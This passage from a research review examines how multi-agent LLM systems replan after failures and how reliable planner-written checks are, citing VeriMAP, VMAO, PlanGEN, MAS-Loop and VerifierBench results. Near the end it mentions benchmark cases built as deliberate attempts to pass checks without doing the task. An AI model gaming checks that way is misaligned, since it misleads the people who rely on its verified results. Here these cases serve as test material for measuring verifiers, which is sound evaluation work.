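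In one test, the system had to find the third song in a list of 24 on a music blog. It did not find the post containing the list with its first plan. It kept the candidate albums, the blog's recurring weekly features and the posts it had ruled out, then made a new plan that added a search based on the weekly features. The system then found the right song, while a version that did not rebuild its plan gave a wrong one.

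Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of rebuilding on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Accuracy was 92.0% with up to one rebuild and 89.5% with none. The system with rebuilding got nine questions right that the version without it got wrong, and the reverse happened on four. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time, so the gain could easily be chance. The system with rebuilding also did more research, averaging 23 worker runs per question instead of 19. Most importantly, because the comparison removed rebuilding altogether, it does not show whether carrying evidence over works better than rebuilding from nothing.

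### Rechecking what depended on a changed output

If a retry changes an output that other agents have already used, their work may be wrong too. VeriMAP avoids this problem because each subtask starts only after those before it have passed, and a new plan starts from the beginning. VMAO carries this risk because it reuses answers that the verifier has already marked complete. Changing something that one of these answers relied on would not in itself trigger a new check.

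*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) applies a rule routine in software build tools: recompute everything downstream of a change and leave the rest alone. In the briefing example, correcting the list of claims means rewriting the briefing, but the list of figures can stay. If the sections change, everything has to be redone.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out how far such damage spreads. If one subtask chosen at random breaks, the expected number that need rechecking, including the broken one, is

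1 + R/n,

where n is the number of subtasks and R is the number of pairs in which one depends on the other, directly or through other subtasks. The briefing plan has four subtasks and five such pairs, which gives 2.25. Four independent subtasks would give 1, and a chain of four would give 2.5. For a chain of 20, the figure is 10.5, so a single failure in a long serial plan puts about half of it in doubt.

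Tewari uses this depth of damage to decide between repairing a plan and replacing it. Repair is better when

(cost of new plan − cost of repair) + σ × (changes in new plan − changes in repair) > quality lost by repairing.

Here σ is the burden that each change places on people or agents who rely on the old plan. As the damage gets deeper, repair takes more effort, changes more of the plan and gives a worse result. The best policy is therefore to repair shallow damage and replan after deep damage. If neither is worthwhile, the system should abandon the goal or hand it to a person. When nobody else relies on the plan, σ is zero, which favours replanning if it takes little effort. But for a system like VeriMAP, that effort should include redoing the finished subtasks.

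Tewari's numerical tests check the mathematics of this model but don't involve real agents. The model does fit the results of a 2026 travel-planning benchmark that Tewari cites, in which full replanning, structured repair and local editing each did best under some conditions.

Any rule based on the graph also needs the graph to be complete. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) points out that shared prompts, model updates and data sources that change without notice can create hidden dependencies. For example, two subtasks with no arrow between them might both rely on the same outdated file.

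### Full history or a diagnosed cause?

The planner also needs some account of what went wrong. A full history probably includes the cause, but irrelevant detail can make the cause hard to find, and seeing the earlier attempts can keep the planner close to an approach that failed. VeriMAP limits the history to the three generations nearest the failure. Xu and colleagues suggest that later systems look for specific signals, such as the type of error or a pattern across retries.

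A diagnosis is shorter, but a wrong one leads to a repair in the wrong place. Even people struggle to find the cause. In the study by Luan and colleagues, three trained annotators independently chose the same faulty step in only 74% of runs. In the GPT-4 experiments, giving more detail than a bare verdict often helped little.

A prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gives the model the history and has it judge whether the old plan is salvageable. The model then either starts over or continues from the last successful action.

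### Revising the whole plan or part of it

Some systems limit replanning to the part that failed. In *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026), the planner can revise only the current subtask, and finished or independent ones stay as they are. This protects good work, but a planner that sees only one part may be unable to make it fit the rest.

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested this directly. They took 200 correct plans and made 1,150 broken versions, for example by removing a step. GPT-4o then received a broken plan with written feedback and revised it in one of four ways:

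- It rewrote the whole plan.
- It rewrote a selected part and saw only that part.
- It rewrote a selected part but could see the whole plan.
- It wrote a list of edits, which a program then applied.

The feedback in this benchmark was generated text that described how to undo the damage. Only a separate study with 13 participants used human feedback.

The researchers ran the revised plans for 50 mathematics problems. The table shows how often they gave the right answer:

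| Change needed | Whole plan | Part only | Part, with whole plan visible | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% |
| Correct a step's description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Assign a different agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 37.0% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
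| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

Rewriting the whole plan was clearly the most reliable method when the connections between steps had to change. For a fault within one step, the other methods did about as well. These figures include only revisions that the system could apply. It could apply every rewritten plan and about 98% of the rewritten parts, but only 197 of 250 lists of edits (79%). Later edits in a list depend on the result of earlier ones, so one mistake can invalidate the rest. If the 53 lists it couldn't apply count as failures, the edit method's average falls to about 44%.

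Revising only part of the plan had just a small advantage in preserving the other steps, which is the main argument for doing it. Rewriting the whole plan also left at least 97% of those steps unchanged on average. When the planner could change how the selected part connects to the rest, average accuracy fell to 18.7%.

A failed check gives the planner much less help than the benchmark's feedback, which described the exact repair. The check in the olympiad example, for instance, shows only that −2 is always a solution. The planner still has to work out whether the plan is at fault, and where.

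He and colleagues ran a smaller test that came closer to this situation. They took 51 plans that contained GPT-3.5 Turbo's own mistakes rather than deliberately added ones, and had GPT-5.4 supply the feedback. Rewriting the whole plan led to a right answer in 20 cases, and rewriting a selected part in only one. Rewriting a part was harder because GPT-5.4 had to find the faulty part before it could give feedback on it. Many of the plans also had several connected faults, mostly wrong links and mismatched inputs and outputs. Newer planners made far fewer such errors. On the same 200 questions, GPT-5-mini wrote only five faulty plans.

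## How much do planner-written checks improve results and plans?

VeriMAP is the best test of planner-written checks because Xu and colleagues compared it with one system that plans without checks and another that plans with a generic verifier. In all three, GPT-4.1 wrote the plans, and GPT-4o-mini did the subtasks and any judging. They also tested two single ReAct agents, one running on GPT-4.1 and the other on GPT-4o-mini. Every system had the same tools for a given kind of task, such as a Python interpreter for mathematics and a search tool for the news articles.

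The table shows the percentage of tasks each system got right. Programming answers were graded with the benchmarks' own tests, and the other answers with a simple automatic rule.

| Test set | Tasks | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4.1 alone | Planning, no checks | Planning, generic verifier | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 500 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 81.1 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
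| BigCodeBench-Hard | 74 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiads | 500 | 25.0 | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP scored highest on all five test sets, but some of its leads amount to only a few problems:

| Test set | Lead over GPT-4.1 alone | Lead over the generic verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 49 | 3 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 3 | 9 |
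| GSM8K | 9 | 33 |
| Olympiads | 2 | 61 |

If we treat the systems' results as independent, chance could explain a difference of up to about 30 problems on MultiHopRAG or Olympiads, 18 on GSM8K and 12 on BigCodeBench-Hard. By that standard, VeriMAP clearly beat the single GPT-4.1 agent only on MultiHopRAG, where the generic verifier did almost as well as VeriMAP, and it clearly beat the generic verifier on GSM8K and Olympiads, where the single agent did about as well as VeriMAP. So with GPT-4.1 as the planner, VeriMAP did not clearly beat both systems on any of these four test sets. Matching GPT-4.1 may still be useful, since the executors ran on a model that solved only 25% of the Olympiads problems alone.

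The second table leaves out HumanEval because its figures are hard to interpret. HumanEval has 164 problems, but no whole number of correct answers out of 164 gives VeriMAP's score of 93.92%, while 139 out of 148 does. Its score in a later test, 91.22%, also fits 148 problems. VeriMAP's results may therefore be missing 16 problems. If those runs never finished and are counted as failures, the score would be about 85%, which is below that of GPT-4.1 alone.

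The number of runs per test is also unclear. Xu and colleagues described all results as averages of three runs in their 2025 preprint, but the version published in 2026 omits that sentence. On the four test sets other than HumanEval, every GPT-4.1 score corresponds to a whole number of problems. Averages of three runs would usually include thirds of a problem, so these scores probably come from single runs.

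### Results with other planners

Xu and colleagues report gains over the next-best single agents of up to 4.05 points on BigCodeBench-Hard and 9.8 points on Olympiads. The BigCodeBench-Hard gain amounts to three more tasks solved out of 74. The Olympiads gain comes from a separate test with OpenAI's o3 as the planner, and the gain with GPT-4.1 was only 0.4 points.

This table covers the other planners, again with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. Each cell gives the scores for a single agent running on the planner's model, planning with a generic verifier, and VeriMAP, in that order. The paper does not report a generic verifier score for the open model gpt-oss-120b.

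| Planner | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.8 / 65.8 / 55.8 | 95.5 / 87.8 / 89.0 | 39.2 / 28.4 / 40.5 | 95.6 / 89.6 / 95.6 | 58.6 / 56.9 / 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4 / 79.0 / 64.6 | 95.7 / 86.4 / 87.6 | 27.8 / 22.2 / 32.4 | 61.4 / 84.6 / 95.6 | 34.2 / 38.1 / 47.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59.8 / – / 71.6 | 93.3 / – / 94.1 | 37.8 / – / 41.9 | 95.8 / – / 95.4 | 64.4 / – / 68.8 |

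The Olympiads results are the best evidence for VeriMAP. With o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it beat both the single agent and the generic verifier by margins that chance would not easily explain. Xu and colleagues also report a gain of 34.2 points over a single Claude agent on this test set, but VeriMAP used o3 as its planner in that comparison. When Claude is also the planner, the gain is 13.5 points.

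Part of the Olympiads gain may come from the planner solving the problem while it writes the plan. A model like o3 reasons at length before it answers, and the instructions and checks it writes could contain much of the solution. The experiments do not show how much reasoning was left for GPT-4o-mini to do.

On MultiHopRAG, VeriMAP scored 10 points lower than the generic verifier with o3 and 14.4 points lower with Claude. With Claude, it also scored lower than planning without checks (74.2%) and 20 points lower than Claude working alone. Nearly all the checks on this test set are instructions to a judging model, so the planner's ability to write code helps little. That may explain why VeriMAP loses its advantage, but it doesn't explain why its scores are so much lower.

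Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model does very well on a task, writing a good plan for the task may be harder than solving it. This fits Claude's results on MultiHopRAG and the results on HumanEval, where o3 and Claude both did better alone than with any team.

On GSM8K, VeriMAP beats the single Claude agent by 34 points, although Claude Sonnet 4 can certainly solve these grade-school mathematics problems. After inspecting the outputs, Xu and colleagues attributed the single agent's low score to prompts and formats designed for GPT-4.1. VeriMAP seems to have avoided that formatting problem, which is useful, but the gap is weak evidence that its checks catch mathematical errors.

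### Do the checks themselves produce the gain?

To measure the effect of replanning, Xu and colleagues also ran VeriMAP and the generic-verifier system for a single pass through the plan. In this version, the systems passed outputs that failed their checks on to the next subtask instead of retrying the failed subtask or writing a new plan.

The table compares the single pass with the full system, using GPT-4.1 as the planner. The last column gives the average number of plans that the full system used per task.

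| Test set | Generic verifier: single pass → full | VeriMAP: single pass → full | Plans used: generic / VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 73.2 → 77.6 | 75.4 → 78.2 | 1.60 / 1.48 |
| HumanEval | 86.5 → 89.0 | 91.2 → 93.9 | 1.05 / 1.33 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 28.38 → 28.38 | 31.08 → 40.54 | 1.07 / 1.85 |
| GSM8K | 82.0 → 87.0 | 89.2 → 93.6 | 1.09 / 1.17 |
| Olympiads | 23.6 → 29.0 | 32.0 → 41.2 | 1.46 / 1.84 |

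VeriMAP did better on every test set when it acted on failed checks than when it ran in a single pass. The largest gain was on BigCodeBench-Hard, where it solved seven more tasks while the generic verifier's score stayed the same. Xu and colleagues credit replanning for these gains and conclude that planner-written checks give the planner more informative signals. But the single pass leaves out retries as well as replanning, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

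VeriMAP may also have done better simply because it made more attempts. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier rarely rejected anything, so the system using it wrote few new plans and had little chance to improve. On MultiHopRAG, the system with the generic verifier wrote more new plans than VeriMAP did and gained more from them. The experiments do not include a control that makes the same number of attempts without feedback. In the GPT-4 experiments by Stechly and colleagues, repeated attempts without feedback accounted for much of the apparent benefit of detailed critiques.

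VeriMAP beat the generic verifier on all five test sets even in the single-pass version, where the verdicts had no effect on the outputs. On Olympiads, it led by 8.4 points in the single pass and 12.2 in the full system, so about two-thirds of the final lead existed before any check could correct anything. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the lead grew from 2.7 points in the single pass to 12.2 in the full system.

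The early lead could come from better plans, which would fit Xu and colleagues' view that writing checks improves planning, or from VeriMAP's structured, named outputs. In the baseline without checks, an executor instead had to find what it needed in the full prompts and raw text from the two previous generations of subtasks.

On GSM8K, the way agents pass data seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems alone but only 57.2% as part of a team with no checks, even though GPT-4.1 wrote the plans. Teams planned by o3 and Claude scored 57.8% and 50.4%. The executors can do the arithmetic, so the teams probably lost information or produced answers in the wrong form.

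Adding a generic verifier for a single pass raised the GPT-4.1 team's score from 57.2% to 82.0%. This is puzzling, because verdicts that lead to no corrections should not change the score. Either the two systems differed in some other way or the single pass did allow some corrections. A cleaner test would keep VeriMAP's plans and data format and replace only its checks with generic ones.

### Market research reports

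Zhang and colleagues tested VMAO, the market research system described earlier, on 25 queries that experts had chosen. They compared it with a single agent that had all the tools, and with a fixed sequence of agents that searched internal documents, the web and financial data, then analysed the results and wrote an answer. The agents in all three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Single agent | Fixed sequence | VMAO |
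|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Source quality | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Completeness measures how thoroughly an answer covers the query, and source quality measures how well a reader can trace its claims. Neither measures accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose completeness because a question such as "Why did customer satisfaction fall?" can have several good answers. They acknowledge that the verifier can confirm that a claim has a source, but not that the claim is true.

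Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, and human experts then reviewed its scores, changing fewer than 15% of them, usually by half a point. Zhang and colleagues note that the grader belongs to the same model family as the agents. A more serious problem is that Opus 4.5 is also VMAO's verifier. VMAO retried answers that Opus had found incomplete or poorly sourced, and Opus then graded the final answers on the same two criteria. The human review reduces the risk that VMAO's answers improved only by Opus's standards, but the experts started from Opus's scores and may not have moved far from them.

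The experiment also does not isolate the effect of checking. Unlike the fixed sequence, VMAO writes a plan for each query, verifies the answers and replans, and Zhang and colleagues did not test versions with one of these steps removed. They report no confidence intervals either.

Completeness rose most on five open-ended strategic questions, such as the risks of expanding into a new region, from 2.8 for the single agent to 4.3. On eight questions about performance, which often have an obvious data source, it rose from 3.4 to 4.1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a first plan for an open-ended question inevitably misses something, so checking and replanning can add more.

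Zhang and colleagues also took the large share of retries as a sign that execution causes more gaps than planning does. The published replanning prompt further weakens that inference, because it requires the replanner to retry every incomplete sub-question and allows new sub-questions only under certain conditions, such as a contradiction between answers. Retries would probably be the most common action under these instructions even if many plans were bad.

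### Is the plan better, or only the answer?

A bad plan can still lead to a right answer, for instance if a strong executor fills in a missing step, and a good plan can fail because a search tool breaks. To measure plan quality separately, somebody has to judge the plan without knowing how the run turned out.

*GNNVerifier* did this by comparing plans with reference plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instead uses a judging model, which is given the user's goal, the available tools and the first written plan. The model is told to ignore everything that happened afterwards and assess whether the plan was a good strategy at the time. VeriMAP's evaluation does not measure plan quality directly, so the claim that writing checks improves plans is supported only by final scores and a single worked example.

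Xu and colleagues tried to train a better planner. They ran VeriMAP three times on each task in a training set and collected pairs of plans for the same task, one from a successful run and one that had failed verification. GPT-4.1 removed pairs in which the two plans were too similar, since the failure might have been bad luck, which left 150 pairs. They doubled this number by having GPT-4.1 add deliberate flaws to plans. They then fine-tuned the GPT-4.1 planner with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred response in each pair.

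| Test set | Original planner | Fine-tuned planner |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 78.20% | 64.77% |
| HumanEval | 93.92% | 93.06% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 40.54% | 37.68% |
| GSM8K | 93.60% | 93.00% |
| Olympiads | 41.20% | 44.85% |

The fine-tuned planner did better only on Olympiads, and chance could explain that gain. Its 13-point drop on MultiHopRAG is too large to attribute to chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the planner less general, but did not investigate further.

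The way they chose the preferred plans may be part of the problem. A run apparently counted as a success if it passed the planner's own checks, even if the answer was wrong. Loose checks are easier to pass, so the training could reward them as well as good plans. This would do the most harm where the checks are hardest to get right. Labelling plans by whether the final answer is correct would avoid this, but it would require tasks with known answers.

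### Judging a plan before and after it runs

*MAS-Loop* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) tested how well a judge can predict a plan's results from the plan alone. For each question, a model called the Orchestrator designed 16 teams of agents, specifying each agent's role, its tools and who passes information to whom. A judge then picked one team, and that team's answer became the final answer. Some judges saw only the designs, while others also saw a record of each team's run.

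There were 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 168 from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder test of research over a fixed set of documents.

| How the system chose an answer | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| One design, no selection | 53.0% | 7.7% |
| Most common of the 16 answers | 55.5% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, design only | 51.5% | 14.9% |
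| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, design and run | 60.0% | 20.8% |
| Trained judge, design only | 57.5% | 11.3% |
| Trained judge, design and run | 60.0% | 22.6% |
| Perfect choice among the 16 | 77.0% | 26.8% |

Reading the designs gave mixed results. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly worse than the system with no selection. Two larger models that read only the designs, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, scored 53.0% and 58.0%. A description of who does what is evidently of limited help in predicting whether the team will succeed.

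Both judges did better when they could see the runs, especially on BrowseComp-Plus, where the trained judge's score doubled. Judging with the runs used about four times as many tokens. A record of a run includes the agents' evidence and answers, so a judge can assess the answer as well as the design. The experiment shows that plans are hard to judge in advance, but not that seeing the run makes a judge better at recognising good plans.

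MAS-Loop is mainly meant to repair a design after it has run. A second model, the Refiner, receives the task, the design, the system's answer and the record of the run, but not the correct answer. It writes a diagnosis and a small change, such as rewriting an agent's role, adding a link between two agents or giving an agent a different tool. The system then runs the revised design on the same task.

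Lin and colleagues trained both models together. The Refiner's reward for a change was the resulting rise or fall in the score. The Orchestrator's reward was the score of its first design, minus 0.3 times any improvement the Refiner made, so it did best by writing designs that needed no repair. Both were small models based on Qwen3-8B.

The Refiner raised the Orchestrator's average score across seven test sets from 41.5% to 43.4%. It also raised the average scores of designs from three other systems by 3.5 to 5.9 points. Every individual score rose, though some by only one question. On HotpotQA, the Orchestrator scored 59.5% when prompted to diagnose and revise its own design, compared with 64.5% when the trained Refiner was used.

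One of the published repairs resembles a planner-written check. The question asked for a specialty food shop with branches in both Mexico and California. The agent searching for candidates chose Northgate Market, although it had noted that it couldn't find a branch in Mexico. The Refiner changed the agent's role to require explicit confirmation of both locations, and the revised team gave the right answer, Churrería El Moro. Nothing in the first design made the agent enforce this condition, but a planner that wrote checks could have included it from the start, since it was in the question.

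### One agent criticising another's plan

A second agent can also review a plan before other agents carry it out. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a detector agent that lists the key requirements in the user's query and matches them against the subtasks. The detector also looks for duplicate or unnecessary subtasks and suggests corrections. Xu and colleagues based their baseline without checks on this system. They describe the baseline as planning without verification, so they presumably left out the detector. Comparing VeriMAP with planning that includes such a detector would show whether checking the plan or checking the outputs works better.

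Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, measured how well a judging model finds errors in plans for household tasks. The plans came from TEACh, a dataset of people controlling a simulated robot to do things like make a sandwich, and contain many pointless or mistaken actions. The judge reads the goal and the list of actions, marks actions to remove and describes any missing ones. A planner model makes the changes, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds.

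The researchers compared the judges' objections with human labels on 1,408 actions. The table shows the share of errors that each judge found and the share of its objections that were correct. In the repeated rounds shown here, the same model was both judge and planner.

| Judge | Errors found, one pass | Objections correct, one pass | Errors found, repeated rounds | Objections correct, repeated rounds |
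|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 89% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75% | 89% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% | – | – |

All four models did much better than the fixed rules. Hariharan and colleagues report that the judges found up to 90% of errors and that up to 100% of their objections were correct, but no judge achieved both. With DeepSeek-R1 as the planner, o4-mini found 90% of errors, but only 80% of its objections were correct. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance between the two measures.

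The judges were good at noticing actions that made no sense in their immediate context, such as switching off a microwave that was not on. They were worse when they had to track a longer sequence of actions. One judge wrongly objected when the robot put a plate on the dinner table and then picked up a second one. Judges also missed cases where the robot picked up an object long before needing it.

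The judge found no further errors in 62% of the plans after one round and 96.5% after three, though it may have missed some. The results measure only error detection, not whether the robot would complete its task with the revised plan. Because people wrote the plans, the judges may do less well on the kinds of mistakes that models make.

### Writing the criteria before scoring the plan

*PlanGEN* (Parmar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to VeriMAP's approach. One agent reads the problem and lists the constraints that a good plan must meet. A verification agent then scores each proposed plan against that list, from −100 to 100, and explains its score. In the simplest version, a model writes five plans and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

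The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro on NATURAL PLAN, a benchmark of 3,600 problems in scheduling meetings and planning trips. The plan is the answer in these problems, so accuracy also measures plan quality. The simplest version matched the reference answer on 60.7% of calendar problems (about 10 points above the best baseline for that type), 43.8% of problems about meeting friends around a city (about 6 points above) and 41.6% of trip problems (about 7 points above).

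One baseline had the model reflect on and revise its own answers, with as many model calls as the five-plan version. This baseline scored 36.8% on problems about meeting friends, while a version of PlanGEN with only the verification agent added scored 43.1%. This suggests that the constraints, not just the extra computation, helped. Parmar and colleagues did not compare their method with taking the most common of five plans, so some of the gain could come from having more plans to choose from.

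A published example shows how errors can enter the constraints. The task was to find one hour on Monday when Michelle, Steven and Jerry were all free. Jerry was busy from 15:30 to 16:00 and again from 16:30 to 17:00, but the constraint agent merged these into one block from 15:30 to 17:00. The error did no harm because the only possible hour was 14:30 to 15:30. If the meeting had needed only half an hour, the faulty constraint would have ruled out 16:00 to 16:30, when everyone was free.

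The verification agent's scores mostly separated successful attempts from failures. In tests on scientific and financial questions, most successful attempts scored between 80 and 100 and most failures between 20 and 40, though a small group of failures scored between 80 and 90.

Higher-scoring plans also did not always lead to better answers when a model still had to carry out the plan. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, PlanGEN chose a plan and a model then used it to work out the answer. GPT-4o scored 48.0% without PlanGEN. Choosing the best of five plans lowered its score to 40.4%, and two other versions of PlanGEN also lowered it. Only the most elaborate version, which switched between search methods, raised the score, to 49.4%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, choosing the best of five plans added almost 8 points on calendar problems but lowered the GPQA score by about 3.

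### When the plan meets the environment

Some of the loss between a plan and its result happens during execution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave models 50 planning tasks in ordinary language. A program checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. In one version, the system wrote a complete plan. In the other, an agent acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time, but a single illegal action ended the run.

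The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but no agent solved more than 40% when acting step by step, even though an agent could always write the whole plan first and then follow it. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from illegal actions. An agent with a critic reviewing its actions did no better than an ordinary ReAct agent. A critic that shares the agent's mistaken view of the current state is unlikely to notice an illegal action, but a check against the actual state could catch it.

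A planner can also make results worse by dividing a task that did not need dividing. In a pilot study, *VReAct* (2026) compared versions of an agent with and without planning. One of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs that treated the question as a single task. In one version, a judge reviewed each plan before the agent could use it and rejected all five. The agent then answered the questions without a plan and got the same results as a version that never planned.

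The judge was probably right to reject the plans, given how badly the planned runs did. But the pilot had only five plans and the judge rejected them all, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised a good one. The groups of runs also differed in whether the system checked its results, so planning may not explain the whole gap between them. The VeriMAP experiments offered no similar choice, since the planner always had to produce a plan. Letting it hand the whole task to one agent might have avoided some of the losses on HumanEval and MultiHopRAG.

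## How reliable are the checks that agents write?

Planner-written checks can make both kinds of error, as GPT-4 did when it judged its own answers. Xu and colleagues report how often each error happened with VeriMAP's planner-written checks and with the generic verifier:

| Test set | Wrong but accepted: VeriMAP | Wrong but accepted: generic | Right but rejected: VeriMAP | Right but rejected: generic |
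|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.2% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| HumanEval | 2.1% | 13.5% | 18.6% | 0.7% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.0% | 71.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | 6.4% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Olympiads | 55.4% | 65.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

They conclude that the generic verifier is often too loose, while planner-written checks are stricter and can be too conservative on programming tasks.

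Xu and colleagues do not state what the percentages are out of, but they are probably shares of all tasks. The false acceptance rate exactly equals the share of wrong answers for the system with the generic verifier on BigCodeBench-Hard (both 71.6%) and for VeriMAP on GSM8K (both 6.4%). The one entry that does not fit is the generic verifier's on HumanEval, where false acceptances (13.5%) exceed wrong answers (11.0%). HumanEval's figures are hard to interpret in other ways too, so the next table leaves them out.

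If this inference is right, dividing by the share of wrong or right answers gives the error rates of the checks themselves:

| Test set | Wrong answers accepted: VeriMAP / generic | Right answers rejected: VeriMAP / generic |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 97% / 84% | 6% / 18% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 39% / 100% | 53% / 0% |
| GSM8K | 100% / 98% | 0.4% / 2% |
| Olympiads | 94% / 92% | 2% / 5% |

On the two mathematics sets, both kinds of verifier accepted nearly every wrong final answer. VeriMAP has fewer false acceptances in the first table because it gave fewer wrong answers, not because its checks caught a larger share of them.

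BigCodeBench-Hard is the exception. The planner's checks accepted only 17 of 44 wrong answers, but they also rejected 16 of 30 right ones. Of the 31 accepted answers, 14 (45%) were right, compared with 41% of all answers, so passing the checks was only weak evidence that a program worked.

The BigCodeBench-Hard estimate is less reliable than the others. It implies that the checks rejected 43 of the 74 final answers. If each of those runs had used all five plans, the average would be at least 3.3 plans per task, but Xu and colleagues report an average of 1.85. Some runs may have stopped early, or some verdicts may come from earlier in the run.

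### Retrying selects for errors the check cannot see

The high acceptance rates apply to the answers left after retries and new plans. Retrying changes which errors remain, so the rates do not mean that the checks miss 94% of the mistakes executors make on Olympiads problems.

In the earlier example, an executor is right 60% of the time, and a check accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 first attempts, 40 are wrong, and the check rejects 28 of those. The executor then retries the rejected subtasks, and some of the new outputs are wrong but pass. After up to three attempts, about 21 of the 100 final outputs are wrong, and about 17 of those 21 have passed the check. If we look only at the end of the run, the check therefore seems to accept 84% of wrong outputs, although it accepts only 30% of them on each attempt. With unlimited attempts the figure would be 100%, because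 the run would end only when an output passed.

When an answer fails a check, the executor may correct it on the next try or make a mistake that the check does not test for. In the olympiad example, the executor could have responded to the feedback by deleting both numbers, and the check would have accepted the empty list.

Checks can therefore improve a system's results even when its final verdicts barely separate right answers from wrong ones. VeriMAP's accuracy on Olympiads rose when it acted on failed checks, but by the estimates above, 42% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 41% of all its answers.

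### What happens when every check must pass?

VeriMAP rejects an output if any one of its checks fails. If each of k checks wrongly rejects a right output with probability r, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

| Each check's rate of false rejection | 1 check | 5 checks | 14 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 25% |
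| 5% | 5% | 23% | 51% |

VeriMAP ran an average of 14 Python checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of correct outputs, a run with only correct outputs would still have a 25% chance of at least one rejection. The 14 checks cover several subtasks and include repeats after retries, so a single output goes through fewer of them.

The loss is smaller if one misunderstanding affects several checks, because they then tend to reject the same right outputs.

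A retry can help when a judging model wrongly rejects a correct output, because the model may accept it the next time. If the chance of rejection is 25% each time and the verdicts are independent, the chance of three rejections in a row is about 1.5%. A mistaken Python check normally rejects the same output every time, so the executor can pass only by changing an output that was already correct.

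### A benchmark for agent-written verifiers

The most detailed test of whether agents can write good checks comes from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*. An agent receives the same instruction and environment as an agent that has to do the task. Instead of doing it, the agent writes a program that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The 222 tasks are of three kinds:

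- **Tool calls (95 tasks):** did the solution call the right functions with the right arguments?
- **States (80 tasks):** did the solution's actions have the right result, such as a correctly changed order in a shop's records?
- **Code (47 tasks):** does a proposed change to a piece of software fix the problem without breaking anything else?

The researchers then ran each program on hidden cases, 4,993 in all. Of these, 1,566 are valid solutions, many of which differ from the reference solution in presentation or method. Another 2,629 contain ordinary errors, and 798 are deliberate attempts to pass without properly doing the task.

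To check that the labels were reliable, Yin and colleagues audited the verifiers that came with an initial set of 267 tasks. For example, they removed or weakened one condition at a time and confirmed that the verdict on at least one case changed. They excluded 45 tasks (17%) for confirmed defects. In 35 of these, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A test suite supplied with a task may therefore be unsound, even though it is an external verifier.

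The main score is

valid solutions accepted (%) + invalid solutions rejected (%) − 100.

Both percentages are averages over tasks. A program that accepts everything scores 0 (100 + 0 − 100), as does one that rejects everything, and a perfect program scores 100. A crash or an unreadable verdict earns no credit.

All 19 models ran in the same harness, the software that manages a model's calls and tools. These are some of the results:

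| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

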